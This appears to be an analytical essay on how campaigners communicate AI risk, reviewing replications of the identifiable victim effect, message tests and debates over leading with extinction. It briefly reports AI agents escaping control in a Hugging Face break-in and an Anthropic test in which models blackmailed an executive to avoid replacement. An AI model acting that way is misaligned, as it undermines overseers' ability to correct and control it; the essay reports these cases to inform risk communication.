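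Even 0.05 was probably too high an estimate. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same results in 2023 and found signs that journals had been more likely to publish the successful experiments. After correcting for this, they estimated a correlation of 0.002. They also repeated the Pennsylvania experiment in a modified form and found that identifying the victim explained between 0 and 0.3% of the variation in people's responses. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only attempt, and as a failed one. Another team repeated an experiment that had compared one sick child with a group of eight and also found no effect among 1,835 Americans.

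The identifiable victim effect has almost no support left as a general rule about donations, but a few narrower claims are still open. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) told people that a charity either "has" selected or "will" select a family to receive a house, and said nothing else about the family. People gave more when the charity had already chosen. Lee and Feeley left this experiment out of their average, so their result does not count against it, but researchers would need to repeat it with a much larger sample before anyone relied on it. *Helping one or helping many*, a review of 41 studies with 13,259 participants, found that larger groups of victims tend to receive less help, but this finding is about how many victims there are, not whether they are identifiable.

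Advice to campaigners is out of date. In April 2026, *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan 2026) still called the identifiable victim effect "one of the most robust findings in moral psychology". The advice also comes from research on charity, whereas people who warn about AI mostly want new laws. When Shanto Iyengar tested news reports on American poverty, people supported welfare more after reports on poverty in general than after reports on one poor person. A story about one victim may lead people to ask what that person did wrong rather than what is wrong with the rules. Sol Hart found in an early experiment that a story about many polar bears won more support for climate policy than a story about one, but he and his colleagues did not find this difference in later experiments. A campaigner who wants a law therefore has no good reason to prefer one victim over many.

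### Victim stories about AI

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment that Tabi Ward, an Australian student, led for her honours thesis. Ward and her colleagues gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a short story about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or a chemical weapon designed with AI. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one with statistics on the scale of the problem. Participants rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading.

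Concern rose whichever version people read. It was 0.06 points higher after the single-victim stories than after the statistical ones (p = 0.016), equivalent on average to one reader in seventeen answering one point higher. Given the margin of error, the true difference could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. This is compatible with the replications on donations, which also allow for a very small effect.

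Readers rated the single-victim stories as more vivid, and vividness accounted for 0.04 of the 0.06 points. The researchers could not distinguish the remaining 0.02 from zero, and it made practically no difference whether the risk seemed controllable. They concluded that vividness fully explained the effect, which is a little too strong because they measured vividness but did not vary it separately. Some readers may have found a story vivid because it had worried them.

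One caption in the write-up is almost certainly wrong. It reports that readers found the stories about one victim less vivid, the opposite of the result in the text, and it could be right only if less vivid stories had made people more concerned. The caption also numbers the two versions 0 and 1, while the analysis numbers them 1 and 2, so someone may have swapped the labels on the chart. The raw data are public, and comparing the average vividness ratings would show which result is correct.

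The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was set in the future, while the others came from news reports, which suggests that a story can be compelling without a real victim. But a nerve agent would probably frighten people in any story, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the story being fictional.

The researchers drafted the stories with ChatGPT in June 2023, when few people had heard of AI agents, and none of the four subjects is a system that escapes human control. A commenter on *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* doubted that the result applies to existential risk, because making those scenarios too specific seems to backfire. The experiment didn't test such scenarios, so its results don't show whether the commenter is right. Readers already know that deepfakes can happen, so adding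 detail to a story about one doesn't give them a new reason to doubt it.

### Dreaded, unfamiliar and still unreal

Starting in the 1970s, Slovic, Fischhoff and other psychologists asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on many characteristics. Slovic found that two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity, summed up most of the answers. Dread is high when people see a hazard as uncontrollable, deadly and able to kill many at once, or when the people who bear the risk are not the ones who benefit. Unfamiliarity, which he called "unknown risk", is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe, poorly understood by scientists and slow to show its effects. Nuclear power scored high on both. The public therefore tends to discuss such hazards a great deal, as *Laypeople and Experts risk perception of Cloud Computing Services* (2015) notes, and it often underestimates hazards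 that score low on both.

Researchers have used this approach to study AI, but most have not measured where it falls on Slovic's two dimensions. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) and *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) instead examine how people weigh AI's risks against its benefits. By Slovic's definitions, a catastrophe caused by systems that people cannot control would probably score high on both dimensions. A program that recommends films would score low on dread, so a single score for "AI" would hide this difference.

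If catastrophic AI risk has both features, it should be one of the most discussed dangers. It isn't, and the mismatch may arise because Slovic's ratings, like most polls on AI, measure how concerned people are about a risk, not how readily it comes to mind. People can also recognise a threat without being frightened by it. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) treats seeing AI as a threat as necessary but not sufficient for fear.

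Familiar uses of AI can also make the technology seem safer than its makers say it is. *Perception Gaps* notes that, across many technologies, people who see more benefit tend to see less risk. Suppose that Denise's dental practice uses a chatbot to write appointment reminders, and it gets patients' names right. When she reads a warning about AI systems that do not exist yet, she may judge it by her experience with that chatbot.

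Trippenbach and colleagues list three further barriers to taking extinction seriously: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, find it hard to connect the extinction story to their own lives, and underestimate exponential growth because they expect change to continue at about its present pace. Something that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year and more than five hundredfold in three years, but few people would guess the second figure from the first. The last barrier matters only if AI keeps improving at such a rate, and a sceptic who expects progress to level off is not making a mistake about exponential growth.

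### Disasters nobody has lived through

People learn to deal with many shared problems by living through them. When each fishing crew takes as much as it can, the stock shrinks, and the crews may eventually agree on limits. Economists call this kind of problem a tragedy of the commons. In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016) contrasts it with rare catastrophes, which give people no chance to learn. He says societies neglect these catastrophes for three reasons. People have no examples to recall, which he calls the "unavailability heuristic". They become numb when the victims are too many to imagine. Lawsuits and penalties also fail to deter anyone, since a large enough disaster could destroy both the company responsible and the courts.

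Wiener thinks the usual pattern of concern reverses for these risks, with experts worrying more than the public. He also argues that the best reason to act early is that people cannot learn from experience, and not just uncertainty. The first disaster could be the last, so waiting for it would teach people nothing. *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, makes the same argument.

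The argument explains why a lack of victims doesn't prove that people are safe, but it doesn't help identify which untested dangers to take seriously, because it applies equally to an invented disaster. People who fear an AI catastrophe still have to show that it is likely enough to worry about, and sceptics can deny this while accepting everything Wiener says about psychology.

The word "extinction" may mean something different to the public than to the people who warn of it. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought that going from 99% to 100% was a greater loss than going from peace to 99%, because it would also end all future generations. But he expected most people to think the opposite. Schubert (2018) explained this prediction and discussed testing it in a talk, *Psychology of existential risk*.

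*The psychology of existential risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested Parfit's claim about how most people judge human extinction, and largely supported it. The 2,507 participants, from Britain and the United States, thought that extinction should be prevented but did not find it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left some survivors. In Parfit's example, 1% of people survive. At today's population, that is about 80 million people, roughly as many as died in the Second World War.

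Schubert and colleagues concluded that people thinking about extinction focus more on the deaths and suffering than on the future that would be lost. More participants judged extinction uniquely bad when the disaster made people infertile without killing them, or when extinction would mean losing a utopia. Most listeners therefore seem to hear an extinction warning mainly as a warning of mass death. Saying that billions could die probably gives them the same reason to care as saying that everyone could. A communicator who wants to argue from future generations will need to explain why those people matter, since few listeners will think of them first.

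### Stand-ins for a victim

Communicators can still give people something to picture, such as a fictional character, an accident that could have been worse or an experiment in which an AI system misbehaved. Some of these are better evidence than others that a catastrophe could happen. An example that would be just as likely to exist if the claim of catastrophe were false makes the claim easier to picture but is not evidence for it.

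A story about a fictional victim can help someone who understands the words "loss of control" but has no idea what would happen. It isn't evidence that the risk is real, because a novelist can write about a nurse whose hospital loses power during an AI attack whether or not such an attack is possible.

Fiction may also change people's feelings without changing what they support. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) tested something close to an invented victim in a climate change experiment with 1,654 American parents. The parents read either a factual report or an AI-written letter, written as if from a person living in the future or from their own child in the future. Both letters raised parents' concern for future generations more than the report did, but neither had a detectable effect on their support for climate policy or their donations to an environmental charity.

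Detail can make a fictional event seem more likely than it is. In the early 1980s, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in the coming year, and asked another group about an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. The second group gave the higher probability, although the first group's question also covered any flood caused that way. A detailed story about an AI takeover can mislead readers in the same way, because each added step makes the story easier to imagine but less likely to come true exactly as told. Readers who notice this may reject the whole warning because of one weak step. A communicator who wants to inform people should say that the story is one of many possibilities and not a forecast.

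Near misses can be evidence, but people disagree about what they are evidence of. In studies of decisions that nearly ended in disaster, including decisions about a space mission, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people often treated a lucky escape as a success and became more willing to take the same risk again. In later work with colleagues, they found that people became more cautious when a description stressed how close the disaster had come. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody at the time, but it greatly increased public opposition to nuclear power in the United States. Slovic argued that people had taken it as a sign that engineers did not understand the technology as well as they claimed.

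The break-in at Hugging Face could be read as reassuring, because the companies found and contained the agents, or as alarming, because they took days to do so. The incident is evidence for one part of the catastrophic argument, that developers can't reliably control their agents, since such escapes would be less likely if they could. It is much weaker evidence for a risk of extinction, because the agents did limited damage and nothing suggests that they could have resisted a determined effort to stop them.

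In a laboratory demonstration, researchers create the situation they are worried about and see what a system does. In 2025 Anthropic had AI models handle email at an invented company, where they learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Models from several developers often threatened to reveal the affair unless he dropped the plan. This is evidence that a model can, without being told to, take harmful steps to avoid being replaced. It does not show how often a model would do so at work, because Anthropic had closed off most of the easier options. Anthropic had not seen the behaviour in real use.

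Demonstrations are easy to retell badly. "An AI blackmailed its boss" is a memorable headline, but listeners who later learn that the boss was invented may feel tricked, even if the result would have interested them had they known. A presenter can avoid this by saying at the start that the researchers staged the scene and why.

### The deaths of teenagers after chatbot conversations

The best-known victims in the public debate about AI are probably the teenagers who killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots. Some of their parents have publicly called for new laws. A campaigner worried mainly about human extinction may be tempted to start with these deaths, but it is hard to say whether she should.

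Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death, but it had already acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. That acknowledgement supports one part of the argument for catastrophic risk, which is that companies release systems before they can reliably control their behavior.

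The Raines' complaint alleges that a chatbot responded terribly to a boy in distress. That is not evidence that future systems could pursue goals of their own and overpower people. A reader could believe everything in the complaint and still find an AI takeover far-fetched.

Speakers could still reasonably mention such deaths. The same few companies build the chatbots and the more powerful systems, under similar commercial pressure, and a speaker who left out the most serious harm so far would give an odd account of the industry. Some bereaved parents also want as many people as possible to hear what happened.

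Parents who agree to speak about chatbots and children have not agreed to appear in an argument about extinction. They may think that argument is wrong, or worry that it will make their own call for safer products look extreme. The way campaigners describe a suicide can also do harm. Reporting guidelines advise journalists not to describe the method or attribute the death to a single cause, because vulnerable readers may imitate the suicide. A campaigner who wants a clear villain has a motive to name a single cause anyway.

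Sympathy can also prompt action that does not help. Loewenstein and Small describe how Americans gave so much blood after the attacks of 11 September 2001 that a large surplus had to be destroyed, because the need for blood had not risen. People moved by a teenager's death will probably ask for age checks and parental controls. These are sensible responses to that harm but would do nothing about an AI agent that breaks out of its test environment.

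Suppose Denise signs a petition after hearing a speaker describe a boy's death. She thinks she has signed for age limits on chatbots, but the petition asks for an international ban on AI systems more capable than people. She might well have supported the ban, but the speaker never gave her the chance to decide. The speaker could have said that the boy's death shows how poorly companies control today's chatbots, but that the petition is about her fear of much worse from more powerful systems. Denise could then have agreed with one point and not the other. The boy's parents could make the same choice if the speaker showed them the petition before asking to use his story.

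## Whether to lead with extinction or with present harms

A campaigner who fears human extinction can say so in her first sentence. Or she can start with lost jobs and harm to children, which more people already worry about, and hope that public anger over those will produce laws that also guard against extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues make the fullest case for starting with present harms. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and a think tank called the Centre for Future Generations, and their argument has four premises:

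1. Governments will not restrain AI companies unless the public presses them to.
2. Messages about extinction do not get the public to act.
3. Messages about jobs and children do.
4. Laws that the public demands because of jobs and children can also reduce catastrophic risk.

The strategy depends on all four being true. If the last is false, for example, a campaign could draw crowds over chatbots and children without reducing the risk of catastrophe.

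Governments have sometimes acted on AI without much public pressure. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and California's legislature passed an AI safety bill the next year, when hardly any voters named AI as a priority. But Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and California's governor vetoed the bill. This fits the view of Trippenbach and colleagues that officials and organised interests decide what happens when the public isn't paying attention. They also cite research that credits nearly 300 American interest groups with changing a policy since 1945, though a list of successes doesn't show how often organised pressure works.

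### Whether people shut out reminders of death

The main evidence that extinction messages fail is that three years of prominent warnings produced no mass movement. Those warnings were mostly open letters and interviews, and nobody ran a campaign of the same size about jobs, so it is hard to say whether one would have done better. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar inference. It notes that legislators have done little, although 80% of Americans told Gallup in October 2025 that they wanted rules for AI safety and data security, even if development slowed. The post also mentions industry lobbying, which could have blocked a campaign about jobs just as easily.

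Trippenbach and colleagues also offer a psychological reason for the failure. According to terror management theory, proposed in 1986, awareness of death causes anxiety, and people protect themselves by holding on more tightly to their self-esteem and their culture's values. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" will catch people's attention and then make them defensive, so most will dismiss it.

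The laboratory evidence for this defensive reaction is poor. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) reported an attempt by 21 American laboratories to repeat a well-known 1994 experiment, in which people who had written about their own death showed a stronger preference for an essay writer who praised the United States over one who criticised it. About half the laboratories designed the new experiment with advice from the theory's leading researchers. Neither they nor the others found the effect, with more than 2,200 participants in total. In the paper's final version, published in 2022, the pooled difference was 0.07 standard deviations, and the margin of error included zero.

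Klein and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the theory. The laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around Trump's first election, and one of the original researchers had said they would not run a study about patriotism at such a time. But other teams, including Treger, Benau and Timko (2023) in *Not so terrifying after all*, have also failed to find the effect. In *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects*, Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) combined 64 results on a related prediction, that reminders of death make people follow whichever social norm is on their minds. The average effect was 0.34 standard deviations, but correcting for selective publication gave estimates from −0.36 to 0.15.

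A large test supported one part of the theory, that a reminder of death makes people think of death for a while. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, had 3,447 people in 11 countries write about either their own death or dental pain. Those who wrote about death came up with more death-related words afterwards, such as "coffin" when given "COFF". This is still far from evidence that people reject what a speaker says when it reminds them of death.

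Even if the defensive reaction were real, it would not clearly make the extinction warning less effective. Someone who holds more tightly to her values after hearing it may want AI companies stopped, if those values oppose machines ruling people. The theory also fits badly with other evidence that Trippenbach and colleagues present. The public searched for "AI regulation" in response to stories about teenagers' deaths, and messages about weapons of mass destruction did better in their test than messages about inequality. Large movements also formed against nuclear weapons. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that those campaigners had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many could remember bombed cities. That may be right, but it attributes the difference to how familiar the danger was rather than to the fear of death.

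They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that the theory applies to messages about AI. A campaigner can reasonably ignore this part of their argument. Researchers have much better evidence on the separate question of whether frightening messages need to come with a remedy.

### What the message test measured

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Using a survey method called MaxDiff, they showed each respondent 15 sets of four messages, chosen at random, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling message in each set.

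Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages, so each of the 18 messages appeared about 3.3 times per person (60 ÷ 18) and about 3,540 times across the whole sample. If a respondent picks a message about jobs as the most compelling of four and one about extinction as the least, the researchers learn which message she prefers in five of the six possible pairs. They don't learn which she prefers of the two she didn't pick.

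A simple way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as least compelling from the number of times they picked it as most compelling, then divide by the number of times it appeared. A message shown 3,540 times, with 700 picks as most compelling and 1,100 as least, would score about −0.11. People pick one message of each kind from every set, so the scores of all 18 messages average about zero. Some messages must therefore score below zero, even if all of them would move people to act.

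Suppose 20 people in every 1,000 would sign a petition without reading any message, 40 would sign after reading the extinction message, and between 45 and 60 would sign after reading any of the others. The extinction message could come last in a MaxDiff test even though it doubled the number of signatures. It could also come last if it put people off and only 10 signed. The Seismic test can't distinguish these cases, because every respondent saw many messages and there was no comparison group that saw none. It also measured which messages people preferred, not whether they would sign a petition.

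Messages about jobs did best on average. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least between messages. Existential risk had the lowest average. The paper's abstract overstates this result by saying that existential risk came last "across all demographics". It came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. That exception is weak evidence that young people are more receptive, because a sample of this size would normally include only about 120 people of that age, and neighbouring ranks could easily swap.

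Weapons of mass destruction, a catastrophic risk if AI helps someone build them, scored above two present harms, inequality and mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues think that worries about global security raised the score. Or people may find misuse easier to believe than loss of control, which would match the polls in which more Americans put misuse first. If so, a campaigner who wants to talk about catastrophe has a better opening in these weapons than in extinction, and does not need to start with jobs.

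With only three messages per theme, one unpopular message can also pull down the theme's average. In the mental health theme, people disliked a message in the voice of someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average rose to zero. Three different sentences about extinction might likewise have scored better or worse.

The test gives limited support to the claim that messages about jobs mobilise people. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that participants cared a lot about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone with that view could pick the jobs message as the most compelling in every set and then retrain instead of writing to Congress.

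The people most likely to act may also have different worries from the average respondent. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and looked for groups that were both concerned about AI and civically active. One group, which it called "World Guardians", was older and wealthier than average, voted often and signed petitions. Its members felt their jobs were fairly safe from AI, but 57% worried about AI making decisions in war. They might respond better to a warning about catastrophe than to one about unemployment.

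The Seismic Foundation campaigns on AI and wrote the messages it tested, so it may have written better ones for the themes it expected to do well. But Trippenbach and colleagues are not hostile to the extinction warning, and they say in a footnote that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. They add that people like them are unusual. This is a reason to be cautious about average rankings, because a message most respondents ranked last could still recruit the few who act.

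### The case for saying "extinction"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) put the extinction warning in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, will kill everyone if anyone builds it with anything like today's methods. A few months before the book came out, Soares wrote MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, which asks others who fear this to say so openly. He writes that listeners are "very good at picking up on your social cues", so a speaker who seems ashamed of the belief teaches them to treat it as shameful.

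Soares thinks many people who fear superintelligence talk about milder risks because they expect those to be better received. He describes a dinner at which his companions told an elected official that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that his own worry was much bigger. He feared that superintelligence could wipe out humanity and that this might begin within three years.

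In a discussion of his essay *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger* on the forum LessWrong, Soares said that the milder message takes time away from the main danger and confuses people who are trying to understand the situation. He said it can also make enemies of people who agree about extinction but disagree about the smaller issue, and that listeners may sense the speaker is holding something back. In the essay he calls such communication "useless at best" and possibly harmful because it "smells fishy".

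Soares's main example is SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to say much more about extinction and to demand stronger rules. After the veto, one drafter concluded that the bill had already been slightly too controversial. Soares thought politicians had mistaken it for ordinary regulation of a growing industry, because people who expected everyone to die would not ask for annual reports. His description understates the bill, which would also have required developers to be able to shut down their models.

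Soares admits that the veto fits both readings, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. He also said on LessWrong that he remembers expecting a franker bill to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation. His advice is therefore more useful to a campaigner who wants to change what people talk about over several years than to one who needs a majority this session.

Soares sees better evidence in the endorsements for his book. He and Yudkowsky approached seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares acknowledges that this evidence is selective. Few of the celebrities he wrote to replied, and most elected officials declined to comment, though some praised the book in private. Someone who reads the whole book also gets the argument for its title, while a participant in a message test sees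 only a sentence, so the endorsements may not contradict the Seismic ranking.

Several LessWrong commenters supported frankness without sharing his confidence. One pointed out that speakers can be frank about a more modest belief, such as that the risk is real and society is doing too little about it. Another, who leans towards a 25% chance of catastrophe, said he could not honestly tell people that AI development "should stop" without specifying how, because some ways of stopping it could make things much worse. A third thought politicians had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had become more capable, which would have happened whatever campaigners said.

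ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has talked frankly about extinction with British politicians. Before it began, staffers and members of Parliament told the group that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". According to García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026. The first ten signatures were the hardest to get, and after 40 or 50 the signatories began introducing her to colleagues. Her advice is "Don't make arguments others can't repeat", and she gave every party the same message because politicians compare notes and would stop trusting her if it varied.

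The signatures show that the staffers were wrong about the word "extinction". They are weaker evidence of how many politicians believe the warning, because the statement attributes it to Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads, and calls only for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Someone could sign without expecting extinction or wanting a ban. There are some signs of deeper support. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports two debates in the House of Lords, and a cross-party amendment in March 2026 that would give ministers last-resort powers over data centres and AI models. But ControlAI did not brief a separate group of politicians about jobs instead, so nobody knows whether that would have worked better.

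Politicians whom a campaigner meets in person also differ from a public that sees a message for a few seconds. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026), who devised ControlAI's plan, argues that the two groups have the same problem, which is that most people in both have not heard of extinction risk. He concludes that campaigners should inform them and worry less about seeming respectable. This was more plausible when he wrote it in February than after the news of September 2026. By then, most Americans were telling pollsters that they were at least somewhat concerned about AI threatening human survival, but they lacked a reason to rank that threat above the cost of living.

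The argument about policy is harder to answer than the argument about persuasion. People who worry about jobs may ask for retraining or a tax on automation, and people who worry about children may ask for age checks. Trippenbach and colleagues also warn that a campaign could stall at "age restrictions on chatbots or symbolic bans". They expect campaigners to keep pushing for broader laws after the first success, whereas Soares would rather ask for what he wants from the start.

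The argument about trust applies mainly to speakers who hide what they care about. A speaker who worries about both jobs and extinction doesn't deceive anyone by mentioning jobs first. But someone who thinks, as Denise did, that she is signing a petition for age limits on chatbots has a fair complaint when she learns that it was for a ban on superintelligence.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* also criticizes leading with extinction, arguing that AI safety advocates raised the alarm before they had built a coalition broad enough to turn people's anxiety and anger into political action. This criticism is about timing, so advocates who speak frankly about extinction could accept it and build the coalition as well.

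### Starting with the present and working up

A speaker can also cover both kinds of danger in one talk. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a message that begins with present problems, such as jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy. The message then moves to an emerging problem, the break-in at Hugging Face, then to catastrophes that people or AI systems might cause in future, and ends with specific laws. Engagious, an American research firm, developed this sequence in dial tests, which are focus groups whose participants turn a dial to show their reactions moment by moment. The participants were conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

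In the first round, on 28 and 29 July 2026, the script supported the catastrophic part with warnings from the AI executives Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. By the second round, on 13 and 20 August, more was known about the Hugging Face break-in, and Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of what the agents had done. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like guesswork in July now seemed plausible to them, and Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

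This is the best evidence so far that a real incident persuades people better than a famous name does, but it is weak because there was no control group and Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds. It replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber", which AI users did not believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored better. The new script also admitted that the risk sounds like science fiction, and participants responded by naming films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Any of these changes could have made the catastrophic part more believable. Three weeks of news could also have done so, even among people who had missed the break-in.

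The summary gives no sample sizes or dial scores and does not name a client. Focus groups are usually small, and these left out moderates. Engagious never tested a different order, so the tests do not show that the present has to come first. A speaker who opened with the Hugging Face incident might have done just as well. The incident will also surprise people less now that more of them have heard of it.

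In the first round, participants supported all six laws in the script whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. The laws included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting, an emergency "kill switch" and tighter export controls on AI chips. If the same is true of the wider public, a campaigner who wants these laws does not have to convince anyone that AI could end humanity. But none of the six would stop or pause the development of superintelligence, which is what Soares and ControlAI want. Such a large sacrifice probably needs the extinction argument, because lost jobs alone would hardly justify it.

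Conservatives accepted these specific measures more readily than "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if the United States restrained itself, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Liberals were more likely to doubt that companies would obey the rules. Engagious also tested a script by AI optimists, and participants did not believe its promises about health, food and the economy. Engagious calls the script's arguments weak, so the safety message may have looked better beside them than it would have beside stronger ones.

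### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Many critics of the extinction warning think it draws attention and concern away from the harms AI is already causing, a supposed effect known as crowding out. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, an article disputing the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made a similar case in *Scientific American*.

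Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether this happens to individual readers. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ only in subject. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

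The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms.

| Rating of present harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
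| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

Crowding out would produce negative numbers, and the only negative one is the fall of 0.42. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and they adjusted their results because some differences will look real by chance in so many tests. After the adjustment, the fall was borderline significant (p = 0.051), and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. Only the rise of 0.18 was clearly distinguishable from zero. Participants in every group also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

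The result is good evidence against the simplest form of crowding out, in which a reader who hears about extinction stops caring about bias. It is weaker evidence about attention, because participants could rate every danger highly without choosing between them. Research on climate change and Covid-19 suggests that attention is more limited than concern, and a newspaper with space for only one article on AI has to choose which danger to cover. The participants also read only a few headlines once, so the experiments can't show the effects of years of coverage.

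Critics often worry more about how extinction warnings affect legislators and funders than about how they affect readers. Kayser-Bril cites European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, who repeated the extinction warning in September 2023 and moments later praised the voluntary rules that large AI companies had accepted in the United States. Some months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. The sequence suggests, but does not show, that talk of extinction influenced her position on the Act, since industry lobbying alone could explain it.

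Other evidence from 2023 suggests the opposite. Biden's executive order came five months after the extinction statement and dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, more than twice its previous grant. Foundations plan grants months ahead, so this one may reflect earlier priorities. When Hoes and Gilardi's article came out, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, said that he had been wrong about distraction. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, and he also did not think that the two camps had harmed each other's influence on policy.

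### Whether concern about present harms carries over

Carry-over is the supposed spread of concern from present harms to catastrophic risk, or to policies that reduce it. Hoes and Gilardi tested the effect of extinction headlines on concern about present harms, so their finding is not evidence of carry-over, though it is sometimes taken as such. The Seismic strategy needs an effect in the other direction. Learning that AI could kill everyone gives people no reason to think better of biased software, but those who are angry about biased software may decide that extinction is a distraction. The experiments collected some relevant data, because the people who read about present harms also rated existential risks. Hoes and Gilardi do not analyse that comparison in their article, but they have published the data, so another researcher could.

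Trippenbach and colleagues rely mostly on an analogy with the environment, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually became one political cause. They call this a guide to thinking and not a prediction. They also argue that laws written for one harm can help with another. An outcry over chatbots and suicide could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, which would also help against more dangerous systems. The public does not need to think about catastrophe for this to happen, but it depends on how legislators write the law, since a test for harmful advice to teenagers will not show whether an agent can escape from its developer.

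Their search data weakly suggest that public attention to one AI danger carries over to others. When searches about AI and suicide jumped in August 2025, searches for "AI extinction" also rose a little. Trippenbach and colleagues treat the smaller rise as incidental to the suicide story. Some people who came for one danger may have gone on to read about the other, but the searches could have come from different people. Polls offer similarly weak evidence. People who expect AI to take jobs tend to be more pessimistic about it in other ways, but some of them may just be gloomier about technology in general.

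An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would randomly assign people to five groups and give each group a text of the same length.

| Group | Text | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| A | An article unrelated to AI | Provides the baseline |
| B | Harm to jobs and children | Compared with A, whether concern carries over to catastrophic risk |
| C | Extinction | Compared with A, whether the warning raises concern or puts people off, and whether it crowds out present harms |
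| D | Jobs and children, then extinction, with the connection explained | Compared with B, whether the speaker has to make the connection |
| E | The same material as D, with extinction first | Compared with D, whether the order matters |

Before mentioning AI, the survey would ask everyone to name the country's most important problems. It would then ask about three kinds of policy. Age checks for chatbots would help only with present harms, an international limit on the most capable systems would help mainly with catastrophic risk, and independent testing could help with both. Participants would also divide a fixed budget among these policies, so that they could not simply support everything. Finally, each could send a real letter to a representative about one policy of their choice.

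A month later, the researchers would ask the same questions again in a survey that looked unconnected to the first. They could also test the argument about trust then, by telling half of group B that the organisation behind the text mainly wants to prevent extinction and asking everyone in the group how much they trust it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 50% to 55%, the researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group at the end. If a third dropped out, they would have to start with about 12,000 in total, slightly more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

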